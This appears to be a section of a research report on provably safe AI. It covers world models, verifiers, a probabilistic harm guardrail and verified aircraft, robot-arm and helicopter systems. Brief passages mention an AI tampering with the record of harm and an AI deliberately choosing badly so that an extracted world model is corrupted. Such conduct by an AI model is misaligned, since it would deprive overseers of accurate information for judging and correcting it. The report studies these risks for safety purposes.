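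The team also tested a guardrail that used the true theory. When it allowed any action with up to a 10 percent chance of an explosion, the agent still died often, because 25 actions at that limit carry a combined risk of 93 percent. Limiting the risk of each action is therefore a poor substitute for limiting the risk of the whole plan, even with a perfect model.

More data can make the method less conservative. If the true chance of a burn is 0.1 percent and the two theories start with equal weights, roughly 1,500 steps are enough, on average, to reduce the weight of the 1 percent theory to below one in 20,000. But data can separate only theories that predict different observations. In one example from the paper, one theory describes when harm occurs and another describes when the system records harm. The two make identical predictions until the recording fails. A small α keeps both theories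 under consideration, which could help prevent an AI from tampering with the record. It also keeps theories that wrongly predict that some harmless, untried action is deadly, and the team lists limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

Both bounds also assume that the true theory is among the candidates. This plays the same role as davidad's assumption that the set contains something close to reality, but is formally stricter. If every candidate leaves out the soup, a long run of smooth deliveries will concentrate the weight on the one that best predicts them. Bengio and colleagues suggest that deriving bounds from partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, might avoid the need for a complete theory.

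### LawZero's Predictor

In June 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit developing a system called Scientist AI. The system would estimate how likely an AI agent's actions are to cause harm and block those that are too risky, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025).

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind it. The central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that learns to approximate the probabilities an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give to statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X is true", so that it estimates what is true instead of imitating what people say.

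The guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer, which is the do-nothing baseline. It blocks the release if the logarithm of the odds rises by more than a set amount. This roughly limits how many times larger the risk may become. The guardrail treats an increase from one in a million to two in a million the same as an increase from 10 percent to 18 percent, because both double the odds. The log-odds of an impossible or certain event are infinite, so the method keeps every probability in this comparison slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

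Bengio, Richardson and colleagues point out that the baseline assumes withholding is the cautious option. If the soup robot stops, it could block a fire exit with a pot of hot liquid. They say that a system that takes actions needs a conservative default policy, and somebody would have to show that this default is safe.

Their main theorem bounds the probability, under certain assumptions, that training produces a Predictor that systematically understates harm. It measures harm by the ideal Bayesian probabilities given the available data, not by what would actually happen. They leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, and they exclude harm from errors that result only from too little data or computing power. The theorem therefore does not address the precision problem. The 2024 bounds were at least an attempt to solve it, by assuming that the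 true theory was among the candidates.

The Predictor may still omit less than a hand-built model. Its statements can go beyond a fixed list of variables, so a network trained on many descriptions of kitchens could assign a high probability to "the soup will slop over the rim when the robot brakes", even if no engineer thought of it. However, the user gets an estimate from a large neural network instead of a certificate that a small program can check.

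LawZero has yet to show how well this works at full scale. In July 2026, it announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which it described as essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). *AI Safety* (2026) proposes using the Predictor as one safeguard among several. For example, before an AI agent installed a software patch, the system would compare the predicted harm with fixed thresholds. Independent verification and operational controls would add further protection.

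## What changes when a capable AI chooses the plan or writes the model?

An AI that compares thousands of routes for the soup robot and keeps the one with the best predicted result will tend to pick routes that depend on mistakes in the world model. This is because a route can look good either by being good or by crossing a place where the model is too optimistic. An engineer who suggests a route is not looking for those mistakes. If an AI also wrote the model, people may not know what the model leaves out.

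### How search favours flattering errors

Suppose that 1,000 candidate routes would each bring the pot to 0.2 metres from a person, although the specification requires at least 0.3. The model's errors in predicting this distance are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, so each route has a 2.3 percent chance of wrongly passing the check. If the errors on different routes are independent, about 23 routes pass, and the one that looks safest appears to stay about 0.36 metres away. With a million such routes, that distance rises to about 0.44 metres, because a longer search finds larger errors even when the model is equally accurate.

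A firm limit on the error would remove the problem, because the verifier could subtract it from every predicted distance. But engineers usually estimate such limits from test runs that weren't picked for how good they look in the model. The guarantee for the brake model, for instance, covered only new runs from the same mix of conditions as the old ones, and a planner changes that mix by choosing plans that look good in the model.

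In an example from Yu's survey, a robot approaches an obstacle that has dropped out of view. Its model loses track of the obstacle and predicts a clear path, the planner picks that path, and a short delay leaves too little time to stop. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a rarely used shortcut with a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its data don't include the forklifts that drive there.

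Safety specifications have the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an easily measured proxy for harm may track real harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. A specification therefore has to be more accurate when a strong planner is optimising against it than when it is used only to judge ordinary behaviour.

### A ring missing from the code

Language models can write world models as ordinary programs, which people can read and verifiers can analyse. *Foundation World Models* proposes having a language model write such a program, a model checker test it against the specification, and the language model revise it after each counterexample. The model checker can't find an object, such as a forklift, that is missing from both the program and the specification. Somebody also has to compare the program with the world, and one easy way is to check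 whether it reproduces recorded trials.

In *An Enclosed Mode Is a Gauge Choice*, Aguilar Martín (2026) tested what such a check misses by simulating a small vehicle that moves around a plane. A small reward lies behind its starting point and a much larger one lies ahead, but a ring-shaped band surrounds the larger reward and stops anything that enters it. The band is too thick to jump over, so the vehicle does best by turning back for the small reward.

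The experiment has three stages:

1. A language model receives a description that omits the ring, together with records of 40 trials in which the vehicle took 80 random actions each. It writes a program that predicts the vehicle's motion.
2. The system accepts the program if it reproduces every recorded step to within 10⁻⁹. If it does not, the language model can revise it up to five times.
3. A planner uses the program to compare possible actions, and the vehicle carries out its choices in the true simulation.

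A random trial touches the ring with a probability of 3.12 percent. The chance that 40 independent trials all miss it is

(1 − 0.0312)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.28.

In the main experiment with GPT-5 models, 6 of the 20 sets of trials contained no contact with the ring. Every program written from those sets omitted the ring but still passed the check, and the planner drove straight at the large reward and got stuck. Smaller tests with Qwen and Claude models gave the same result. Those records contained no evidence of the ring, so a better language model could not have found it in them.

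Aguilar Martín summarises the risk in a rule:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ.

Here N is the number of trials, and rarity is the probability that one random trial reveals the omission. The play cost measures how much the planner loses by relying on the faulty program:

play cost = (score with true rules − score with program) / (score with true rules − score of random actions).

A play cost of 0 means the planner does as well as it would with the true rules, and 1 means it does no better than acting at random. The play cost for the ring was about 1.12, so the danger after 40 trials is about 0.3.

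About 146 trials would reduce the chance of missing the ring to 1 percent. The number needed grows in proportion to how rare the contact is, so a hazard that appears in one random trial in 100,000 would take about 460,000 trials. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) applies the rule to a cart on a track, using a hand-written program that omits a wall. Random trials reach the wall less often when it is further away.

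| Chance that a random trial reaches the wall | Danger after 20 trials | After 40 trials | After 80 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.7% | 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| 8.0% | 0.196 | 0.037 | 0.001 |
| 1.1% | 0.818 | 0.650 | 0.410 |
| 0.24% | 0.930 | 0.886 | 0.804 |

The planner hit the wall in all 20 test runs at every distance, including the distance at which only one in 400 random trials reached the wall. The large reward lay beyond the wall, so a planner that had no information about the wall always headed toward it.

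### When the trials do reveal the hazard

The other 14 sets of trials each included at least one contact, but none of the programs that passed on them had a working ring. With one prompt, six programs written from these sets passed because the language model had added a special case for the exact spot where the vehicle had stopped. These programs reproduced the record but predicted free movement everywhere else.

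New trials catch many programs of this kind. Across all versions of the ring experiment, 214 programs passed the trials that the language models were given. Aguilar Martín tested each program on 40 new trials, and 121 programs failed, always at a contact with the ring. The new trials can also miss the ring. If the two sets of 40 trials are independent, both miss it about 8 percent of the time.

Rules for simpler hazards were easier to recover. For a wall on a track or a stop on a pendulum, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts when the records contained a contact, according to Aguilar Martín. For a patch on a plane, they and a second family of models never recovered the rule in 156 attempts. Newer models may well do better on the patch, but when the records contain no contact, they can improve only by guessing from general knowledge that something is missing.

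That exception matters for real kitchens. Nothing about an abstract plane suggests a hidden ring, but a language model's training text contains many descriptions of soup spilling. The language model might therefore include the liquid in a world model even if the trial data contains no spills. It is less likely to account for wear on one particular door sill.

### How far the toy worlds support the general point

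The factor (1 − rarity)ᴺ is the probability that an event of that rarity never occurs in N independent trials, so it applies to a warehouse as much as to a simulated ring. The loss measured in play may not carry over in the same way, because Aguilar Martín designed the worlds to make the omission harmful, with the best reward directly behind the hazard.

The ring experiments also show when an omission is harmless. If a program wrongly treats the inside of the ring as solid, no trial from outside can reveal the mistake, but it does no harm because the vehicle can't get inside. Cutting a channel through the side of the ring that faces the start removes nearly all the play cost, since the straight route now works. A channel of the same width on the far side leaves the play cost at 1.12. A world model therefore has to be right wherever a competent planner might go, but not everywhere.

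The harm in these simulations was also only a lost score, so the planner could learn from mistakes without hurting anyone. In one version, it treated the stretch of boundary around each contact as forbidden and kept that restriction between runs. It touched the ring twice in the first run and never again, but a robot that learned to handle hot soup this way would burn someone twice before it learned to prevent burns.

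An earlier experiment with board games supports the same point. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a language model wrote a program to reproduce the rules of a small war game but left out a tiebreak. The program reproduced every sampled move and agreed with the true rules in more than 98 percent of the positions that its planner visited. Yet the planner won 40.4 percent of its games, compared with 49.5 percent for a planner that used the true rules. The tiebreak decided 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. Giving the language model more examples did not help.

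In a second test game, a faulty program showed no mismatches in 8,156 checks over 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed four mismatches, so the check rejected the program. For a physical plan, the equivalent test would be to carry out a plan of that kind in the world or in a trusted simulator. If such a simulator existed, the verifier could use it as the world model; otherwise, people would have to take the risk that the proof was meant to rule out.

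A defender of sampling could object that physical errors rarely hide in one tiny region. Aguilar Martín proves that this is true of smooth systems. Suppose that neither the real dynamics nor the model can change its output by more than L times the change in its input. If the model is wrong by η at one point, it must be wrong by more than ε everywhere within a distance of

(η − ε) / 2L.

With L = 2, if the error is 10 centimetres at one point, it is more than 2 centimetres everywhere within 2 centimetres of that point, so nearby tests can reveal it. But when a wheel hits a sill or a pot hits the floor, its speed changes almost instantly, and no useful L exists. Many physical injuries involve such contacts. Even for smooth models, the cart's test trials could rule out a large error only in a region that contained 1.9 percent of the situations the planner queried.

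### Learned models and their warning signs

Many robots use neural networks, rather than readable programs, as world models. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) studied how such networks fail. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, gripping objects and arcade games. They trained a network with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the action taken.

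They found three kinds of error, all most common in situations with little training data. The network can misread the scene before it predicts anything, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from its training data. It can ignore the action and produce a plausible video that would look much the same whatever the robot did. It can also predict impossible events during a longer sequence, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

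Hansen and Wang also tested three warning signs that need no extra labels:

- how much a predicted frame changes when the network turns it into an image and encodes it again
- how much the prediction still moves in the later stages of generating it
- how much predictions differ between runs with different random noise

On 9,000 sequences held out of training, all three warning signs rose with the actual error. The network then chose which actions to try next, favouring those with the strongest warning signs. It adapted to an unfamiliar environment with as few as 50 new trials.

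This is good evidence that developers can find many weak spots and fix them. But a verifier needs a limit on the error, and a signal that rises with the error on average doesn't provide one. The data-collection method is also better suited to simulators than to real kitchens, because it deliberately tries the actions whose effects are least certain. Training data from kitchens will contain few serious burns, since the people recording it try to avoid accidents, so the data may be sparsest around the hazards.

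Developers often train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty, but that disagreement can shrink even as the error grows. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested this measure on the recurrent network behind Dreamer, a well-known family of world models. Disagreement reflected the uncertainty of individual predictions, but it did not reliably reflect the error that built up over long imagined sequences. Those sequences drifted towards situations that the training data covered well, so the networks agreed more and more while their predictions diverged from the real environment. For example, a model could start with an overfull soup pot and gradually drift to predicting one filled to a normal level, and every network would then confidently predict that nothing spills.

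The results are compatible, because Hansen and Wang tested sequences of only 24 frames, or 1.6 seconds, on a different kind of network. Together, the results suggest that warning signs work better for the next second than for a whole delivery. Dalrymple and colleagues say that many learned models are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. They expect powerful AI systems to create such situations, so developers should assume that conditions will change after deployment.

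According to Yu, models that compress a scene into a short internal description may leave out a hazard, and models that generate video may look realistic while getting the physics wrong. Models trained to predict only task rewards can miss hazards because two situations may have the same expected reward but require different actions to stay safe. For example, the level of soup in a pot hardly affects how soon the robot delivers it, so training only on delivery times does little to make a model represent the soup level.

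### What checks the robot's behaviour?

An independent checker could catch some of these errors. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, from human observers to formal proofs. They found that methods which give early, frequent verdicts with little effort generally reveal less about whether the robot did the task properly. For example, a robot's own confidence score takes almost no effort to obtain, but it describes the robot's network instead of what happened in the room. A person watching the robot can judge almost any task directly but works slowly.

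Formal checks are easy to repeat and can give strong guarantees, but they need a correct estimate of the current state as well as an accurate world model and specification. Some widely used tests check whether every object has ended up in the right place. These tests work only in simulation, where the computer has each object's position.

Because real trials are slow, developers increasingly test robots inside learned video models. A generated video may show a robot succeeding at a task it would fail in reality, so in one system that Wan and colleagues describe, a person judges every video. Another system trains a model on people's ratings to judge the videos that nobody has time to watch, which again raises the question of how well a learned model handles unfamiliar cases.

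A second learned model gives little protection if it makes the same errors as the first. Yu warns that a system can fail at prediction and evaluation at once if both use the same data or internal representations. For example, if neither model's training data included worn door sills, the planner could choose a route across one and the checker could approve it.

### Does a dangerous AI prove that an accurate model is possible?

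Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if sufficiently accurate world models were possible. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the claim that a competent agent must have learned a world model.

The theorem covers a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals of up to n subgoals in sequence, such as "fetch the pot, then cross the corridor, then stop at the table". A goal can also offer a choice between two such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

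Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method gives the agent goals it can meet in either of two ways. The agent's choice shows which way is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability. This works regardless of the agent's internal design. The estimate is more accurate when the goals are deeper and the agent fails less often, so an agent that is good at long tasks must encode an accurate model of common events.

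The theorem also supports Dalrymple and colleagues because it implies that no agent can be reliably good at long tasks in a part of the world too unpredictable for anything to learn its dynamics. An AI that can't predict where a pinball will be after 12 bounces can't make a dependable plan that relies on the ball's position then.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. The table applies it to an optimal agent (δ = 0) with goals of depth 101.

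| True probability | Largest possible error | Error relative to the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.07 | 0.14 times |
| 1 in 100 | 0.014 | 1.4 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0014 | 14 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00014 | 141 times |

An estimate for an event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 could therefore be anything from zero to about 15 in 10,000, which is too imprecise to check a plan against Dalrymple's cap of 1 in 10,000. Reducing the error to a tenth of the true value would take goals with about two million subgoals. Richens and colleagues also show that the error eventually falls in proportion to 1/n if the agent is optimal. Even at that faster rate, the goals would still need around 100,000 subgoals, give or take a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify.

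An agent can be as successful as possible at an either-or goal without knowing how rare a hazard is. Suppose a robot carrying soup can choose between completing 100 identical trips without a spill and completing them with at least one. The first option is more likely to succeed whenever the chance of a spill is below about 0.7 percent per trip. An optimal agent therefore makes the same choice whether that chance is one in 200 or one in a million, even though the robot's safety depends on the difference.

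Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on different amounts of experience and recovered the probabilities from the agents' choices. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem's requirement that agents be competent at every goal may therefore matter less in practice, at least in small worlds.

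They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not encode a world model. Its choices can be optimal even if we can't infer anything about the environment's probabilities from them. A machine that is dangerous because of what it does in the next instant, such as a fast robot arm near a person, can therefore be highly competent, and this would not be evidence that an accurate world model exists.

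The argument from capability has another gap, because causing harm can require much less knowledge than ruling it out. An AI trying to disable a ventilation system needs only one plan that works and can correct its mistakes along the way, while a verifier has to account for every harmful outcome an accepted plan might have. An AI may also cause harm unrelated to its goals, as the soup robot could if it is excellent at delivering soup on time but knows very little about burns.

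Even if the agent encodes an accurate model, people still have to extract and understand it. Richens and colleagues suggest that extracting world models from capable agents could help make those agents safer, but they leave scalable methods to future work. They stress that the theorem does not show that an agent uses the model to plan. Extraction also depends on the agent trying to achieve every goal people give it, so an AI that deliberately chose badly could corrupt the extracted model.

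The extracted model is a table of probabilities. The test world needs 2,000 entries, one for each combination of starting state, action and next state. The simplest corridor model, with a million states and five actions, would need up to five trillion. An auditor could read any single entry, such as a 3 percent chance of moving from state 418,202 to state 97,311, and learn nothing about whether a person gets burned.

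People also have to define the states before extracting the table. If their definition includes the position of the pot but not the level of the soup, the table can't represent a spill, no matter how much the agent has learned about spilling.

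## What do verified physical systems show about the gap between model and world?

An engineer who writes a world model by hand can leave out a relevant detail, such as the soup, as easily as an AI can. Several teams have verified parts of real machines, including aircraft, robot arms, a helicopter and a Mars lander, and their experience shows which omissions mattered.

### Instructions to pilots

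Large passenger aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration led the development of its successor, ACAS X. The designers of ACAS X calculated a huge table of scores in advance, one for each possible instruction in each situation. They wanted to make near collisions unlikely without alerting pilots more than necessary. In a near collision, two aircraft are within about 150 metres of each other horizontally and 30 metres vertically.

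Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the developers to check this table. It covers about 649 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier instructions, which is too many to follow each one into the future. The team therefore proved a theorem about a simple model of flight and then compared every entry with it. The model tracks the horizontal distance r, the height difference h and the relative vertical speed v:

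dr/dt = −c, dh/dt = −v and dv/dt = a.

Here c is a constant closing speed and a is any vertical acceleration that the instruction permits. For example, after an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (7.6 metres per second), the pilot must react within five seconds, and the aircraft then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until it reaches that rate. For each instruction, Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which obeying the instruction in any permitted way avoids a near collision. Using KeYmaera, the forerunner of KeYmaera X, they proved that no near collision can occur in the model if the aircraft are in the instruction's safe region each time the system issues one.

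Each safe region has two descriptions, one suited to the proof and one that lets a computer check a table entry with simple arithmetic. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how the safety proof carries over from the first description to the second.

The time an instruction takes to work depends heavily on what the model assumes about the pilot. If both aircraft are flying level at the same height, a pilot who reacts at once to the instruction to climb gains the necessary 30 metres in about 5.6 seconds. But the model also allows a pilot to spend the five-second delay accelerating downwards at up to a third of gravity, and the same instruction then takes about 30 seconds to produce that separation.

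Jeannin and colleagues compared the table with the safe regions for a pilot delay of three seconds. In 15.2 billion entries, or 2.3 percent, the table gave an instruction outside its safe region when another would have been provably safe. The other 97.7 percent include situations in which no available instruction passes the test, so they are not all safe.

One of these counterexamples assumes that the pilot reacts at once. An aircraft is climbing at 15 metres per second, and another, 1.2 kilometres away and 370 metres higher, is descending at the same rate. If both carry on, they will pass through the same height long before they meet. But the table's advisory for the first pilot is not to climb, so the aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the other one passes 20 metres from it. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault mainly to a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and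 the developers began to improve that part of the system.

Many of the other counterexamples arose because the model treats each instruction as final, whereas the real system can strengthen or reverse it. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for one later correction, which reduced the count from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million. Both figures assume a five-second delay. The lower one applies if the pilot barely changes vertical speed on their own initiative, and the higher one if they may accelerate at up to half of gravity. With the same aircraft and table, the assumed pilot behaviour alone changes the number of suspect entries 28-fold.

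The comparison covers only the table's entries, while the real system also blends neighbouring entries to handle situations in between. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call it a thorough test, not a verification. They also found that the developers had independently discovered, in simulations, behaviour like that of the descending aircraft.

The model assumes perfect sensors, two aircraft that never turn, and a pilot who always obeys. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after the collision avoidance system TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. The model doesn't include air traffic controllers, so it cannot represent that accident.

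Later work weakened the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. It proves that, from certain starting positions, the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, whatever the second pilot does within a fixed limit on acceleration. Some limit is necessary because nobody can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft.

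### Replacing the table with a neural network

The score table takes up a lot of memory. According to *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), a neural network that imitates it needs a thousandth of the storage and performs about as well in simulation. A proof about the network alone can establish only which instruction it gives for which input. Checking whether the aircraft collide requires closed-loop verification, which follows the network and the aircraft together because each instruction changes the network's next input.

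*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) reports closed-loop proofs of safety for networks inspired by ACAS X. The proofs assume limits on how the aircraft can move, and looser limits can lead to unsafe encounters. A later paper on ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, states its main result in its title: *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022).

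*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks networks against the safe regions from the original proof, so it doesn't have to analyse the flight dynamics again. In one counterexample, a network issues an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then immediately issues one to descend equally fast.

### Robot arms that may touch people

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, a safety system for robot arms that share a workspace with people. An AI can choose the arm's movements, and the shield checks them about 167 times a second. Each check covers one short step of the intended movement followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. The arm takes the step only if both are safe. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed,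 so it always has a verified way to stop.

The shield uses a very coarse model of a person, in which any part of the body can move in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second. In the soup robot's corridor, a similar limit let the person cover twelve metres during the eight-second plan, so the verifier rejected almost everything. But the shield has to predict movement only until the arm can stop. If that takes 0.3 seconds, a hand can move up to 48 centimetres, which still leaves the arm plenty of room to work.

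The shield also allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below a limit for the part of the body it might hit. For blunt contact, the limit is 1.6 joules for the chest and 0.11 joules for the face. The soup robot's 5 joules would exceed both, and a robot of its weight would have to slow to 0.28 metres per second to meet the chest limit. A sharp edge may hit a hand with 0.375 joules if the hand can move away, but with only 0.02 joules if the arm could trap it against a table. The shield therefore calculates whether trapping is possible.

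To measure how much this detail helps, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws next to a stationary arm. They then simulated how much of its normal path the arm would have completed under different rules. All the rules in the table are provably safe under the team's assumptions.

| Rule | Share of the path completed with a blunt tool |
|---|---|
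| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 metres of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Stop at the last moment before a person could reach the arm | 59.2% |
| Slow to a safe energy, assuming that any contact could trap someone | 82.3% |
| Slow to a safe energy, checking whether trapping is possible (SARA shield) | 92.6% |

More detail made the check less conservative, and the extra calculation could still run in real time. On a real robot arm, the shield completed 93.7 percent of the path, compared with 55.9 percent for the rule that stops at the last moment.

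The team also pressed the arm against a device that measures force and imitates the stiffness of different parts of the body. None of the 100 measurements, taken with four tool shapes, exceeded its limit. The arm also stayed within its energy limits when it struck a pendulum. These results support the model of the arm more than the model of the person, because the team entered the person's position by hand for the force tests.

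The guarantee also requires the motion-tracking system to stay within its stated error and the person not to move into a harmful contact. The limit of 1.6 metres per second on the person's speed comes from an industrial standard, but somebody who stumbles or swings an arm can easily move faster. The injury limits are also uncertain, since those for sharp tools assume that human skin behaves like the animal dewclaws used in experiments.

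An official safety standard can also miss a hazard. The international standard for industrial robots has a reduced-speed mode that treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which even light robots with sharp tools could injure people at that speed.

Much of this success depends on the task being simple. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that researchers often make robot arms safe by relying on features of the particular machine, such as its simple shape and ability to brake. Braking usually makes an arm harmless, but not a soup robot. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) reuses one verified model of an arm for several tasks. In single trials, the arm grasped an object on a cluttered table and pressed a lift button without hitting anything. However, a table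 and a wall are much easier to model than a person. Work on safety around people continues in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) and in *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), which concerns verified runtime monitors.

### A helicopter under attack

Formal verification has one of its best records in HACMS, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran to protect vehicles from hackers. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe how professional hackers first attacked the unmodified vehicles. After six weeks with the documentation and source code, the hackers had found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could disconnect a small quadcopter from its operator in flight and take control of it.

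Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved that attacks that rely on corrupting its memory cannot work. They also proved that the software discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that every valid message that arrives eventually takes effect. An attacker could still jam the radio so that no message arrives. The hackers spent another six weeks on the new version and failed to break in.

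The next test included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Both aircraft now used seL4, the core of an operating system, to keep critical software separate from an ordinary Linux system that processed camera images. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof of correctness has 480,000 lines and took 11 person-years. The hackers started with full control of the Linux system, as if they had already broken into it, but they could not get out of it or disturb either aircraft. They also launched an attack from inside the quadcopter during flight, which destroyed the camera software but did not stop the quadcopter from flying.

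This is strong evidence, because skilled people were looking for a gap. However, besides using proofs, the researchers had replaced the quadcopter's processor and operating system and added checks on messages. The result also concerns how information moves between programs, so the model did not include wind, rotor blades or people on the ground. Ammann cites HACMS as proof of principle for the ARIA programme, whose applications begin with cybersecurity.

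### Memory chips and a Mars landing

HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and its rules barred the hackers from attacking it. But a program can cause hardware faults without physical access to the chip, by using the Rowhammer attack to flip bits in neighbouring memory cells. A proof that one program cannot write to another's memory covers every instruction the program can execute, but it depends on cells keeping their values until something writes to them. If an attacker flips a bit that seL4 uses to record who may access what, the proof no longer applies, even though the code is correct.

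The Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021 using a navigation system that compared pictures of the ground with a map. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked the system's digital design with Questa PropCheck, a formal tool that explores every state the design can enter.

The check covered only the logic of one computer. Nobody proved that the parachute would open, that the map was accurate or that no transistor would fail on the way down. The landing depended on all of these too, so its success is weak evidence of how much the verification contributed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and eliminating software faults would remove only around a fifth of the risk.

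### Bugs at the edge of the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. They found 16, even though all three systems had machine-checked proofs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
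| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece and crashed when it received only part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault could make an incorrect program appear verified |
| Specifications and tests of them | 2 | A specification did not require a duplicated request to take effect only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

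Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols. Unverified systems of the same kind have many such errors, so the proofs evidently worked where they applied. The connecting parts that contained the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code. The team built a testing tool for these parts that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Their sample is small, and they looked less closely at other trusted parts such as the operating system, so the table may undercount bugs there.

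Tests of compilers, which translate programs into machine code, gave a similar result. Fisher and colleagues report that a tool called Csmith found 325 bugs in compilers, including some in CompCert, which has a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in a part that nobody had verified and in its model of the hardware. In about six years of computing time, Csmith found no errors in the verified part, although it found errors in the same part of every other compiler it tested.

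A verified design gives less protection if people then write the program by hand. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, Antithesis, a company that sells testing tools, describes bugs in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi also uses. Raft has a formal specification, but the company points out that each program is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions. The soup robot's checker would face the same risk because, even if it is entirely correct, it depends on other code to supply the pot's position and send the approved plan to the motors.

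### Does verification only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, considers such gaps a basic weakness of Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model, a specification and a verifier don't solve the safety problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen. The talk still recommends formal verification as one method among several.

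Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety argument needs assumptions, and a world model at least states them openly. The aircraft case supports this. The assumption of straight flight was written into the equations, so Cleaveland and colleagues could see exactly what to replace and which parts of the proof had to change. A list of threats might well have included "the other aircraft turns", but it would not have shown the positions from which a pilot can still escape.

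A proof can also replace a broad question with much narrower ones. For the robot arm, the original question was whether it would injure anyone. The proof replaces this with questions such as whether people near the arm ever move faster than 1.6 metres per second, which an engineer can measure. For the helicopter, the question of whether hackers could break out of the camera software became mostly a question about the hardware. In the Mars landing, verification did little to reduce the problem, because the verified logic was a small part of what could go wrong.

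The reply is weaker when an assumption is on record but nobody checks it. Chapar implements published algorithms that explicitly assume a reliable network. Its developers connected it to a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so users could receive outdated data. Rowhammer is a harder case, because few programmers would have thought to write down that memory keeps its contents. The explicit assumptions in a world model are only those that somebody has noticed or that the mathematics forces them to make.

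Threat modelling, like formal verification, can leave out a danger. The two methods work better together, as they did in HACMS. The programme first assumed that attackers would know everything about the vehicle but have no physical access to it, then used proofs to rule out whole classes of attack under those assumptions.

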